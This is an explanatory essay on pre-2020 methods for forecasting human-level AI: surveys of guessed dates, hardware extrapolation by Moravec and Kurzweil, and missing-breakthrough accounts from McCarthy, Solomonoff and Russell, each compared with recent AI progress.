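# Forecasting human-level AI by counting missing breakthroughs, before 2020

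## How the arrival of human-level AI was forecast before 2020

Human-level artificial intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across roughly the whole range of cognitive work. Scientists have tried to predict when it will arrive almost since the first computers were built. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that by 2000 a machine would pass for human in a short conversation about 30% of the time. Since then, forecasts for human-level AI have ranged from a few years away to never.

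Before about 2020, people forecast the arrival of human-level AI in three ways. Many experts simply named a year. Some engineers estimated how much computing the human brain does, then extrapolated the falling price of computers to the year when a machine that powerful would be cheap. Other researchers thought the real obstacle was that nobody knew how to build human-level AI at any price. They believed it needed breakthroughs, meaning new ideas or methods beyond more computing power, data or engineering, so they had to estimate how many were missing and how fast people were finding them.

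### Guessed dates

The best-known study of the years people predicted for human-level AI is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It drew on 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered from the literature since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year with a 50% chance if the predictor gave one, and the median expert's estimate if the source was a group. He sometimes had to guess, because a phrase like "within thirty years" can mean a range or an end date.

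Predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Many predictions nonetheless fell 16 to 25 years after they were made, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. One proposed explanation was that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work look important but far enough away that nobody will check the date during that researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

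Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) most noticed result, that experts' forecasts looked just like non-experts', was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column recording how each predictor had arrived at the date. Its label "expert authority" covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. As a result, five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post of the same title.

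Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about AI forecasts. Its staff cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey averages and entries that were not about general AI, and sorted the predictors by occupation. Armstrong then recomputed his shares for those groups. The median years come from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead | Median predicted year, statements since 2000 |
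|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Forecasts varied with the forecaster's occupation, though the samples since 2000 are tiny (13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each remaining group). The gap is hard to attribute to skill, because people who already think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. People with startling forecasts are also more likely to announce them, and AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than volunteered statements did.

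Sotala argued against guessed dates for human-level AI by citing the disagreement among experts, the failure of earlier predictions, and the psychology of expertise. I would put most weight on the psychology.

Experts judge well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, but forecasters of human-level AI have never been able to check their predictions against its arrival. The typical number of years between a prediction and the predicted arrival also barely changed over time. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of only 0.13 between this gap and the year of the prediction, although most of the predictions date from the last decade or two of the record.

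Experts have since made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Forecasts for AGI also still differ widely. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median of 2050, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects it in two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

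### Waiting for the hardware

Some forecasters extrapolated trends in computer hardware, which they could measure. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started with the retina because he could compare its work with a computer program's. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS). Because the brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. With computing power per dollar doubling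 every year or so, he expected computers this powerful to reach that price before 2030.

Moravec had only a weak check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of that fraction. He also attributed AI's slow start to slow hardware. From 1960 to 1990, the computers that AI researchers could afford stayed at about 1 MIPS, barely enough to match an insect on his scale. If hardware sets the pace, the disappointing progress of those thirty years is very little evidence of how hard the remaining problems are.

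In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls estimating in the 1970s that human-level AI would need 10^12 operations per second, which he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach in about ten years. He raised the requirement to 10^13 by the mid-1980s and to 10^14 in the 1990s. With computing power doubling every year, this hundredfold increase delayed the forecast date by less than seven years. His fading hopes for a giant government project delayed it more.

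The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead counted connections between neurons. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, yet Kurzweil expected a $1,000 machine of that power around 2023, because he assumed that the rate of improvement was itself rising and that the kind of calculations neural networks use would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones.

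Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He thought the software would come largely from scanning the brain and copying its design, and in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) he expected people to have largely mastered the software by 2029. In a June 2024 note printed in Marcus (2024), *clarification from ray kurzweil*, he still expected AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can by 2029.

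Armstrong and Sotala objected that an argument from computing power works only if the forecaster has first shown that AI needs no new insights, and many forecasters skipped that step. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, went further. By Moravec's account, he believed that existing computers were powerful enough and that AI lacked theory, and he jokingly put the shortfall at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

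Still, hardware extrapolation has held up better than its critics might have expected. Grace (2015) found computing prices close to those Moravec's graph had predicted. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, called the method's track record surprisingly good in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), citing Moravec, Kurzweil and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, though Moravec's 1988 forecast of AGI in 2010 was wrong. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra developed a successor to the method, estimating the computing power needed to train a human-level system.

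### Waiting for ideas

Armstrong and Sotala drew a distinction between "grind" and "insight" that explains why it is hard to forecast human-level AI by counting missing breakthroughs. People forecast grind fairly well. Project managers can estimate how long a job will take, and even video games, which involve plenty of creative work, usually come out close to their planned date. Insight is much harder to forecast. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, because there was no good way to estimate when someone would prove it. Forecasting AI was harder still, because mathematicians knew exactly what they were trying to prove, while nobody had an agreed statement of the insights that AI lacked.

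Before 2020, some forecasters listed the capabilities that AI still lacked. Some asked experts what fraction of the distance to human level their subfield had covered. Others didn't try to name the missing ideas and treated them as arriving at random times.

A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive spreads its probability over many years. The forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the median year and a 10% chance of arriving by the 10th percentile. In Epoch AI's summary of a 2022 survey of 738 machine learning researchers, the 10th percentile is 2029, the median 2059 and the 90th percentile 2148.

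The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. With a hazard rate of 5%, the chance that the event has not happened after n years is 0.95^n, which drops to one half after about 13.5 years. If the rate never changes, the waiting time is exponential, and the time already waited does not affect the time left. After forty years at 5%, the chance of waiting at least another 13.5 years is still about one half.

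A forecaster who believed that AGI, if it had not yet arrived, had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year could consistently have put the median arrival date twenty years away in 1960, 1980 and 2000. This makes the habit of predicting AGI in twenty years look more reasonable. However, forty years without AGI would not have changed such a forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance.

A Poisson process models events that arrive independently at a constant average rate. Suppose breakthroughs come once a decade on average and human-level AI needs five more. The chance of getting all five is about 5% within twenty years and about 56% within fifty. These chances depend heavily on the number of missing breakthroughs, which nobody knows.

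A forecaster who does not know the hazard rate should treat a long wait without success as evidence that the rate is low. One derivation of the Pareto distribution, whose heavy tail allows for very long waits, starts from this reasoning. Under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, a problem that has been open for 30 years has a one-in-four chance of still being open at 60 years, and its expected remaining time is 30 years. If it is still open at 60 years, its expected remaining time is 60 years.

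The outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases. If 4 out of 20 comparable research problems were solved in their sixth decade, a forecaster might give AI a 20% chance of being solved in its sixth decade. The inside view means forecasting from the details of how AI would be built. If a design needs three parts, and each independently has an even chance of being ready within ten years, the chance of having all three by then is 12.5%. An outside-view forecast depends mostly on which cases the forecaster chooses for comparison, and it need not give a late date. Armstrong and Sotala count Kurzweil's argument as an outside view because he groups AI with a long run of exponentially improving technologies.

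The main attempts to forecast human-level AI from its missing ideas came in roughly this order:

- 1970s and 1980s: John McCarthy and Ray Solomonoff, both present at the founding of the field, describe the ideas it still needs.
- 2012: the economist Robin Hanson reports what AI researchers think of their own subfields' progress towards human level.
- 2013: researchers apply a Pareto distribution to the wait for AI.
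- 2016: a survey team puts Hanson's question to machine learning researchers.
- Later 2010s: cognitive scientists, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks publish lists of what current AI lacks, and the Median Group, a small research organisation, models the accumulation of past insights.
- 2019: the computer scientist Stuart Russell sets out his own list of missing breakthroughs.
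- 2021: Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turns decades of unsuccessful AI research into a yearly probability of success.

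## McCarthy's and Solomonoff's early accounts of the ideas still missing

John McCarthy thought nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive because it needed ideas that nobody yet had. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, which answers common questions for general readers, McCarthy (2007) wrote that a few people expected to reach human-level AI by writing more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts. Most AI researchers, he wrote, believed that "new fundamental ideas are required, and therefore it cannot be predicted" when it would happen. The piece goes back at least to a preprint that McCarthy deposited in February 1998.

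The "therefore" depends on an argument McCarthy had made much earlier. In a 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he was confident that machines would eventually do any intellectual task that people can, because intelligence is a mechanism and people can program any mechanism. But nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a development programme with a good chance of producing it by a given time. He guessed that the problem was about as hard as using DNA to make an artificial animal that has chosen properties and breeds true.

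McCarthy had once been more hopeful. According to The New York Times' *John McCarthy, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 84* (2011), the Stanford laboratory he began directing in 1964 aimed to build a working artificial intelligence within a decade. He wrote the memo near the end of that decade.

### The missing Einsteins

McCarthy also made the point as a joke, which survives in several versions. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found the earliest version in a 1977 article. In it, McCarthy said AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and explained, "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". He wanted the Einsteins first and thought the work would take five to 500 years.

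In the New York Times obituary, McCarthy's joke calls for 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, adds two Maxwells and five Faradays and dates the joke to 1978, but cites no source. Moravec remembered it as two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy probably told the joke for years and changed the numbers, so 1977 is the best date for it, and the Maxwells and Faradays are the least certain part.

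The Einsteins stand for ideas and the Manhattan Project for money and engineering, much like Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between insight and grind. McCarthy wanted the Einsteins first because, without their ideas, the people on a huge project would not know what to build. He did not name the missing ideas in any version of the remark, and he used decimals to mock the notion of counting them.

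### What "five to 500 years" implies

McCarthy kept his range for decades. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) answered the question of when human-level AI would come with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He never said how likely the years in between were.

That omission greatly affects the forecast. If every year from the fifth to the five-hundredth after 1977 is equally likely, the median is about 2230, and AI has only a 9% chance of arriving within fifty years. If instead every doubling of the wait is equally likely, so that 5 to 10 years has the same chance as 50 to 100, each doubling gets about 15%, and the median is 2027.

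McCarthy gave the same range, five to 500 years, in both 1977 and 2004. If human-level AI was equally likely to arrive in each doubling of the waiting time, the 1977 range had a median of 2027, and 27 years without success should have moved it to about 2093. Restarting the range in 2004 moves the median only to 2054. Progress since 1977 could justify the difference, but McCarthy probably wasn't calculating and gave the range to avoid making a forecast.

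McCarthy allowed for a very long wait because even simple ideas about thinking can come very late. In a recorded talk, *AI will be simple*, he imagined that AI takes 200 years and that somebody then writes a textbook on it. He said the hardest part to write would be explaining why nobody had thought of it 200 years earlier. Leibniz, for example, invented binary numbers but not propositional calculus, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", which Boole invented 150 years later.

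### How McCarthy's view has fared

Almost any arrival date fits a range of five to 500 years, but McCarthy also made claims that later events could test. In the 2004 slides he denied that a thousandfold increase in computer speed, bigger neural networks or more facts in Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, would produce human-level AI. He then listed what a human-level system would need, and warned that his ideas were probably not enough. The system would have to:

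- take in new information without a person redesigning it;
- know about other agents' goals and fears;
- reason about its own mental state;
- reason about what would have happened if things had gone differently.

Rodney Brooks, Gary Marcus and others published lists of this kind in the 2010s.

Today's language models do much of what McCarthy asked for. Users can give them new facts in plain English, and the models can reason about hypothetical events and other people's motives. They are neural networks far larger than any that existed in 2004, and training them took far more than a thousandfold increase in computing power. They also depend on newer ideas, such as the transformer, a network design from 2017, so McCarthy was partly right that ideas were missing. He had allowed that neural networks "should work eventually" if they took a more general approach, but he badly underrated how much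 size would add.

McCarthy's mistake came from his view in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that computers had been fast enough for thirty years and that programs could do only what their designers understood well enough to program. He gave Go as an example of a missing mechanism. People divide a position into parts and analyse each, and programmers had not worked out how to make a computer do the same. Nine years later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, after learning to judge positions from millions of examples. Its designers did not have to work out how people divide the board. If training can produce abilities that nobody knows how to program, a lack of understanding is much weaker evidence of how far away AI is.

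### Solomonoff's milestones

Ray Solomonoff estimated how long the missing steps would take. He had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, and in 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction, as Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026) recounts. His forecast was unusual for its time. Muehlhauser found only three predictions from 1971 to 1992 in the collection behind Armstrong and Sotala's study. All three extrapolated from computing power, and Solomonoff's was not among them.

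*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) divided the development of AI into seven milestones. The dates below use the more likely part of his range for Milestone B and assume that his "few years" before Milestone E means three.

| Milestone | Description | Solomonoff's interval | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth workshop | – | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1–50 years from 1985, more likely 2–25 | 1987–2010 |
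| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5–10 years after B | 1992–2020 |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and absorb most of it | 5–10 years after B | 1992–2020 |
| E | A machine with near-human problem-solving ability in chosen fields | "a few years" after C and D | 1995–2023 |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | about 10 years after E | 2005–2033 |
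| G | A machine with many times that capacity | about 11 years after 10,000 human-equivalent machines cost $100 million | about 2036 |

Milestone E is the closest to human-level AI, though it is narrower than AGI because it covers only the fields the designers choose. Solomonoff wanted them to start with mathematics and science, especially computer science.

Solomonoff relied on judgement to estimate the wait for Milestone B, which he considered the main bottleneck. He thought too few people worked on general theory, and that the commercial success of expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) was drawing bright students away from it. He gave no calculation for C, D or E, but suggested the waits might be as short as five or ten years and "a few years more". He estimated ten years for Milestone F, the time needed to build ten thousand copies of the first human-level machine, assuming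 that hardware costs halved every four years and that the artificial scientists helped.

He calculated only the last step. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the yearly spending on AI computers. Solomonoff assumed that

- dc/dt = R·x, so the community grows with spending and with what a dollar buys;
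- d(ln x)/dt = A·c, so computing gets cheaper in proportion to the number of researchers. He set A = 0.1733, which makes x double every four years while c stays at 1.

Together these give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. When R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Because the growth rate rises with the square of c, c becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R = 1, 11.11 years if R = 0.1 and 21.51 years if R = 0.01.

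Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so a community of ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of repeated halving would cut that about a thousandfold, to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year would then buy a tenth of a community annually, which makes R = 0.1 and the final stage about 11 years long, ending in 2036. He did not take the infinite growth in his equations literally, but he thought research capacity would very likely have grown a hundredfold by then. In his equations, the community takes about five years to double, ten to grow tenfold and eleven to grow a hundredfold.

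In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that he might have underestimated the cost of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, which would add 6 to 13 years. He thought he had also overestimated the size of the machine needed to match the whole community by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas far better than separate scientists can. He expected the two errors to roughly cancel.

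The 51-year total includes no time for finding the missing ideas. It holds only if the software for Milestone E exists by about 2025. If the general theory had come by 2010, as Solomonoff thought likely, that software would have arrived just in time, and the date would have depended on the price of hardware. If the theory took the full 50 years, Milestone E would not come until about 2048.

Solomonoff was almost as unsure as McCarthy about the missing idea. His full range for Milestone B runs from 1 to 50 years, a factor of 50, compared with a factor of 100 for McCarthy's range. Solomonoff's forecast looks much more precise because he assumed that one theory was the main obstacle and that the rest would follow on a rough schedule. McCarthy did not assume this, so he had no schedule of steps to add up.

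### Solomonoff's milestones against the record

Solomonoff's Milestone B has not arrived. Researchers can train systems that solve a very wide range of problems, but they have no general theory of how those systems do it. Solomonoff expected the rest of his sequence to come after that theory, but it has gone ahead without it.

Reading English came first. By the early 2020s, language models had learned from enormous amounts of text and could answer questions about almost any subject, which puts Milestone D at or just after the end of Solomonoff's likelier range. The match is imperfect, because he wanted a machine that takes in what it reads "just as a human does", and most models stop learning from new text when their training ends. He was right about the method, though, arguing that a machine would have to learn English because word meanings shift too much with context for people to program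 them all.

Milestone C followed within a few years. AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that build them, including code used to develop their successors. In mathematics and programming, AI has also reached Milestone E, as the Millennium Prize solution of September 2026 shows. That date is about three years after the end of Solomonoff's more likely range and well inside his full one, which is a good result for a forecast made in 1985. The dates were roughly right, but his reasoning was partly wrong. He doubted that running many expert systems on one very fast computer could produce something superficially like Milestone E without a general theory, because experts cannot spell out what their unconscious minds do. The doubt was reasonable for expert systems, but neural networks learn from examples and do not need the experts' rules.

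Milestone F is harder to judge, because nobody has measured AI's total research capacity against that of the computer science community. Solomonoff correctly expected the first very intelligent machine to be expensive to train and the next ones to be cheap, since one machine's memory can be copied to another. His ten-year gap after Milestone E now looks too long, because companies had already built huge data centres and could run many thousands of copies as soon as a model was ready.

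Milestone G has not been reached, but some of the numbers behind it can be checked. Solomonoff's prices imply that hardware equal to one brain would cost about $10,000 in 2025. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022, does roughly 10^15 operations a second and sold for around $30,000. At that price, hardware equal to one brain costs about $3,000 using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and $600,000 using Kurzweil's, so Solomonoff's figure falls between them.

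Solomonoff was much further off on spending. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI hardware, tens of thousands of times the $10 million he assumed. With that much money, his equations give a final stage of about a month instead of 11 years. But they assume that computing gets cheaper in direct proportion to the number of researchers, and cheaper chips also depend on factories that take years to build.

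## Stuart Russell's list of missing breakthroughs

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed with McCarthy that nobody could date the arrival of human-level AI. Unlike McCarthy in his joke about the Einsteins, he was willing to name what was missing. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, described four abilities that AI still lacked:

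- understanding language, along with the common sense that reading requires;
- cumulative learning, which means building new concepts and theories on top of old ones;
- planning over long time scales, at several levels of detail;
- managing its own computation, which means choosing what to think about.

He wrote that once researchers had solved these problems, "there may be more, but not very many more". He did not think money, data or bigger computers would solve these problems. He dismissed hardware forecasts like Moravec's and Kurzweil's, because faster machines "just give you the wrong answer more quickly". He thought even a team of the field's best experts with unlimited resources would fail if it had only the ideas of 2019.

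The breakthroughs on Russell's list are abilities, and achieving an ability can require one new idea, several or none. He suspected that no single breakthrough would produce language understanding. He also thought researchers might solve the planning problem at any moment by combining existing ideas.

### What Russell thought was missing

**Language.** People pass on most of their knowledge in language, so a machine that could read would not have to rediscover it. In 2019, systems such as IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could extract simple facts from clear sentences but could not follow a long chain of reasoning through many sources. Russell's example of a task far out of reach was to read every document available at the end of 1973 and judge the probable outcome of the impeachment process against President Nixon.

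Short questions were hard for machines too. One school test asked whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass would be best for a roller-skate race. A machine has to work out that the people are racing, not the skates, and that the "surface" is what they skate on. Russell saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because reading takes knowledge and most knowledge comes from reading. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to get around this with NELL, a program that read the web, stored what it found and used that to read more. Between 2010 and 2018 it collected over 120 million beliefs, but it rated only 3% of them as reliable, and people had to keep removing errors such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States.

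In a 2018 interview with the writer Martin Ford, published in *Architects of Intelligence*, Russell proposed testing whether a machine could read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, not multiple-choice ones, showing the derivations behind its answers.

**Cumulative learning.** In September 2015 the LIGO observatory detected gravitational waves from two merging black holes. Its scientists recognised the signal because Einstein's theory, which built on centuries of earlier concepts, had predicted its shape. Deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) seemed to require a system to get from raw sensory data to such a conclusion in one leap, which Russell thought was impossible.

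Russell wanted machines to work out which facts matter for a question and to invent concepts, as scientists do. The day of the week, for example, helps to predict traffic on San Francisco's Bay Bridge but not the shape of a gravitational wave. A robot watching backgammon might notice that players sometimes move extra pieces, and invent the concept of "doubles" to state the rule briefly. Programs could already invent concepts in simple cases, but in harder ones there were far too many possible concepts to search through.

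Russell considered **planning over long time scales** the most important item. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an interview about the book, he said that AlphaGo could think 60 or more moves ahead, while driving to work takes tens of millions of motor-control decisions. He gave Ford a figure of 20 or 30 steps for AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, and in 2020 he gave the physicist Sean Carroll a figure of 50 moves for AlphaGo, in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. He also estimated that a PhD takes a trillion muscle commands. Most of these numbers fit a body that issues 5,000 to 10,000 commands a second. At that rate, a half-hour drive takes 9 to 18 million commands, and AlphaGo's 60 moves would cover about a hundredth of a second.

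People plan at many levels at once. Someone can decide to fly to Paris tomorrow without deciding how to move each finger, and fill in the details along the way. Computers could already plan this way if people gave them the levels. Russell told Carroll about programs that had planned a month of factory production, some 600 million operations.

The missing breakthrough was a way for the machine to invent the levels itself. Engineers could teach a robot to stand by rewarding it for raising its head, but then the idea of standing came from the engineers. Russell wanted a robot that started out knowing only that it could send currents to its motors and discovered for itself that standing up was useful.

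**Managing computation.** To choose a move, AlphaGo ran millions or billions of small computations, each adding one branch to its search. Its designers could find a reasonable rule for choosing the next branch because every computation was of the same kind. Russell guessed that Lee Sedol did no more than a few thousand units of computation per move, but of many different kinds. Lee could divide the board into separate fights, set a goal such as keeping a group of stones alive, or rule out a whole class of moves. McCarthy had made nearly the same point about Go. Nobody knew how to make a program choose well among such varied ways of thinking.

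### Rutherford, Szilard and the refusal to give a date

Russell usually declined to predict when superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would arrive. He drew no sharp line between superintelligent and human-level AI, because a machine that could read as well as a person could soon read everything ever written. He noted that past predictions had gone badly. In 1960 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had expected machines to do any human work within twenty years. Russell also expected machines to overtake people in one area after another, so there would be no single date to predict.

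Russell argued mainly that nobody can predict a conceptual breakthrough, and he supported this with a story from nuclear physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next morning the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in The Times, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes a nucleus and releases more neutrons, which strike more nuclei. He filed a secret patent for a reactor the following year.

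Russell told Ford that Rutherford's prediction for atomic energy was "never" and that the breakthrough came "about 16 hours later". He said AI's missing breakthroughs had nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines, so nobody could say when they would come.

The story is good evidence that a leading expert can be completely wrong about what is possible, but much weaker evidence about how long a breakthrough takes to matter. Russell wrote that the problem went from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than a day, but Szilard had solved only part of it. A chain reaction needs an element whose nuclei release more than one neutron when a neutron hits them, and he did not know of such an element. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea,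 so anyone following the field had time to revise the forecast.

Russell also chose the case because it is striking. To learn how often breakthroughs come overnight, he would have needed a list of many problems that experts thought hopeless, including those that stayed unsolved for decades. Simon's prediction, from the same chapter, is an example of the opposite mistake.

### What the count does imply about timing

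Russell drew one conclusion about timing from his list. He wrote that superintelligence could arrive quite suddenly if AI needed only one more idea, but that people probably had "some breathing space" because it needed several.

In about 2021, Russell told the writer Kurt Andersen, in *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, that he guessed AI had already seen a dozen or 20 conceptual breakthroughs and might need another five or ten. The field was then about 65 years old, so breakthroughs had come every three to five and a half years on average. At that pace, the remaining ones would take roughly 16 to 54 years, and the last would arrive between 2037 and 2075.

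The chance that human-level AI arrives suddenly depends heavily on how many breakthroughs are missing. Suppose breakthroughs come independently, once every four years on average. If one is missing, the chance of getting it within a year is 22%. If five are missing, the chance of getting them all within a year is about one in 150,000.

Russell's own guess was later than his numbers imply. In *Human Compatible* he put his timeline at "say, eighty years", and he told Carroll that he expected human-level AI towards the end of the century, while most researchers expected it around the middle. But he had told Ford that breakthroughs were probably coming quickly, because more talented people than ever were working on AI. If so, the time estimated from past breakthroughs should be shorter, which makes a date near the end of the century harder to justify.

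One weakness of the calculation is that it treats the breakthroughs as separate events. If one method supplies several missing abilities at once, five breakthroughs can take little longer than one. Large language models have come close to being such a method.

### Language: largely met

In a February 2020 interview with Alex Woodson of the Carnegie Council, Russell correctly expected researchers to figure out language in the 2020s. He was slower to accept that they were succeeding, and in *If We Succeed* (2022) he still described language systems' understanding as "brittle and often parrot-like".

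Language models now solve university-level science problems and write out the derivations, which is close to Russell's chemistry test. They can also combine evidence from many sources. According to *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026), a historian used an OpenAI model in November 2026 to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. The Watergate test is harder to run fairly because today's models were trained on text about Nixon's resignation. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 1974.

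Researchers solved the chicken-and-egg problem in a way Russell had not expected. He thought a good deal of hand-coded knowledge would help a program get started, but language models needed very little. A likely reason is that NELL built on its own mistakes, whereas a language model learns by predicting the next word of human-written text, so training corrects it against the real text at every step.

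Russell's tests were about what a machine can do with a text, and by that standard AI has met most of this item. Some critics still doubt that the models truly understand what they read.

### Planning over long time scales: partly met

The best evidence here comes from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. It measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing work that takes an expert two hours, however long the model itself needs.

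METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found some abilities still improving exponentially.

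To finish a programming job that takes an expert two hours or more, a model has to divide it into parts, keep track of them and change the plan when something fails. Russell had told Ford there was "no possibility" of pure deep learning managing long activities, such as taking a vacation or building a factory. METR's results are evidence against that claim for software, although the models also use ordinary programs as tools.

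Language models probably learned much of their planning ability from human text. Russell had pointed out that people learn most of their high-level actions, such as applying for a visa, through language and culture. Models learn these actions from text too, so progress on language brought progress on planning.

METR's tasks leave two parts of the item open. They do not test whether a machine can invent new high-level actions from nothing, as Russell wanted his robot to do. They are also mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and writing code does not require planning millions of muscle movements.

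Models do less well when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Managing computation: partly met

Many language models now reason in writing before they answer. They can try an approach, check it, abandon it, run a program or look something up. This mixture is much closer to how Russell described Lee Sedol's thinking than to AlphaGo's uniform search.

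Written reasoning makes a large difference. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out intermediate steps (their "chain of thought", or CoT). Under those conditions, GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of only about three minutes, and horizons had doubled about once a year since 2019. METR put o3, an older model that could reason in writing, at around 110 minutes, though the comparison is rough because METR's software tasks are quite different from these benchmarks.

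Russell wanted a system that would divide its effort to reach good decisions as quickly as possible. Models can benefit greatly from long deliberation without deliberating efficiently, and developers often leave part of the decision to users by letting them set how much effort a model should spend. AI has gained the varied kinds of thinking that Russell described, but there is much less evidence about how well it chooses among them.

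### Cumulative learning: disputed

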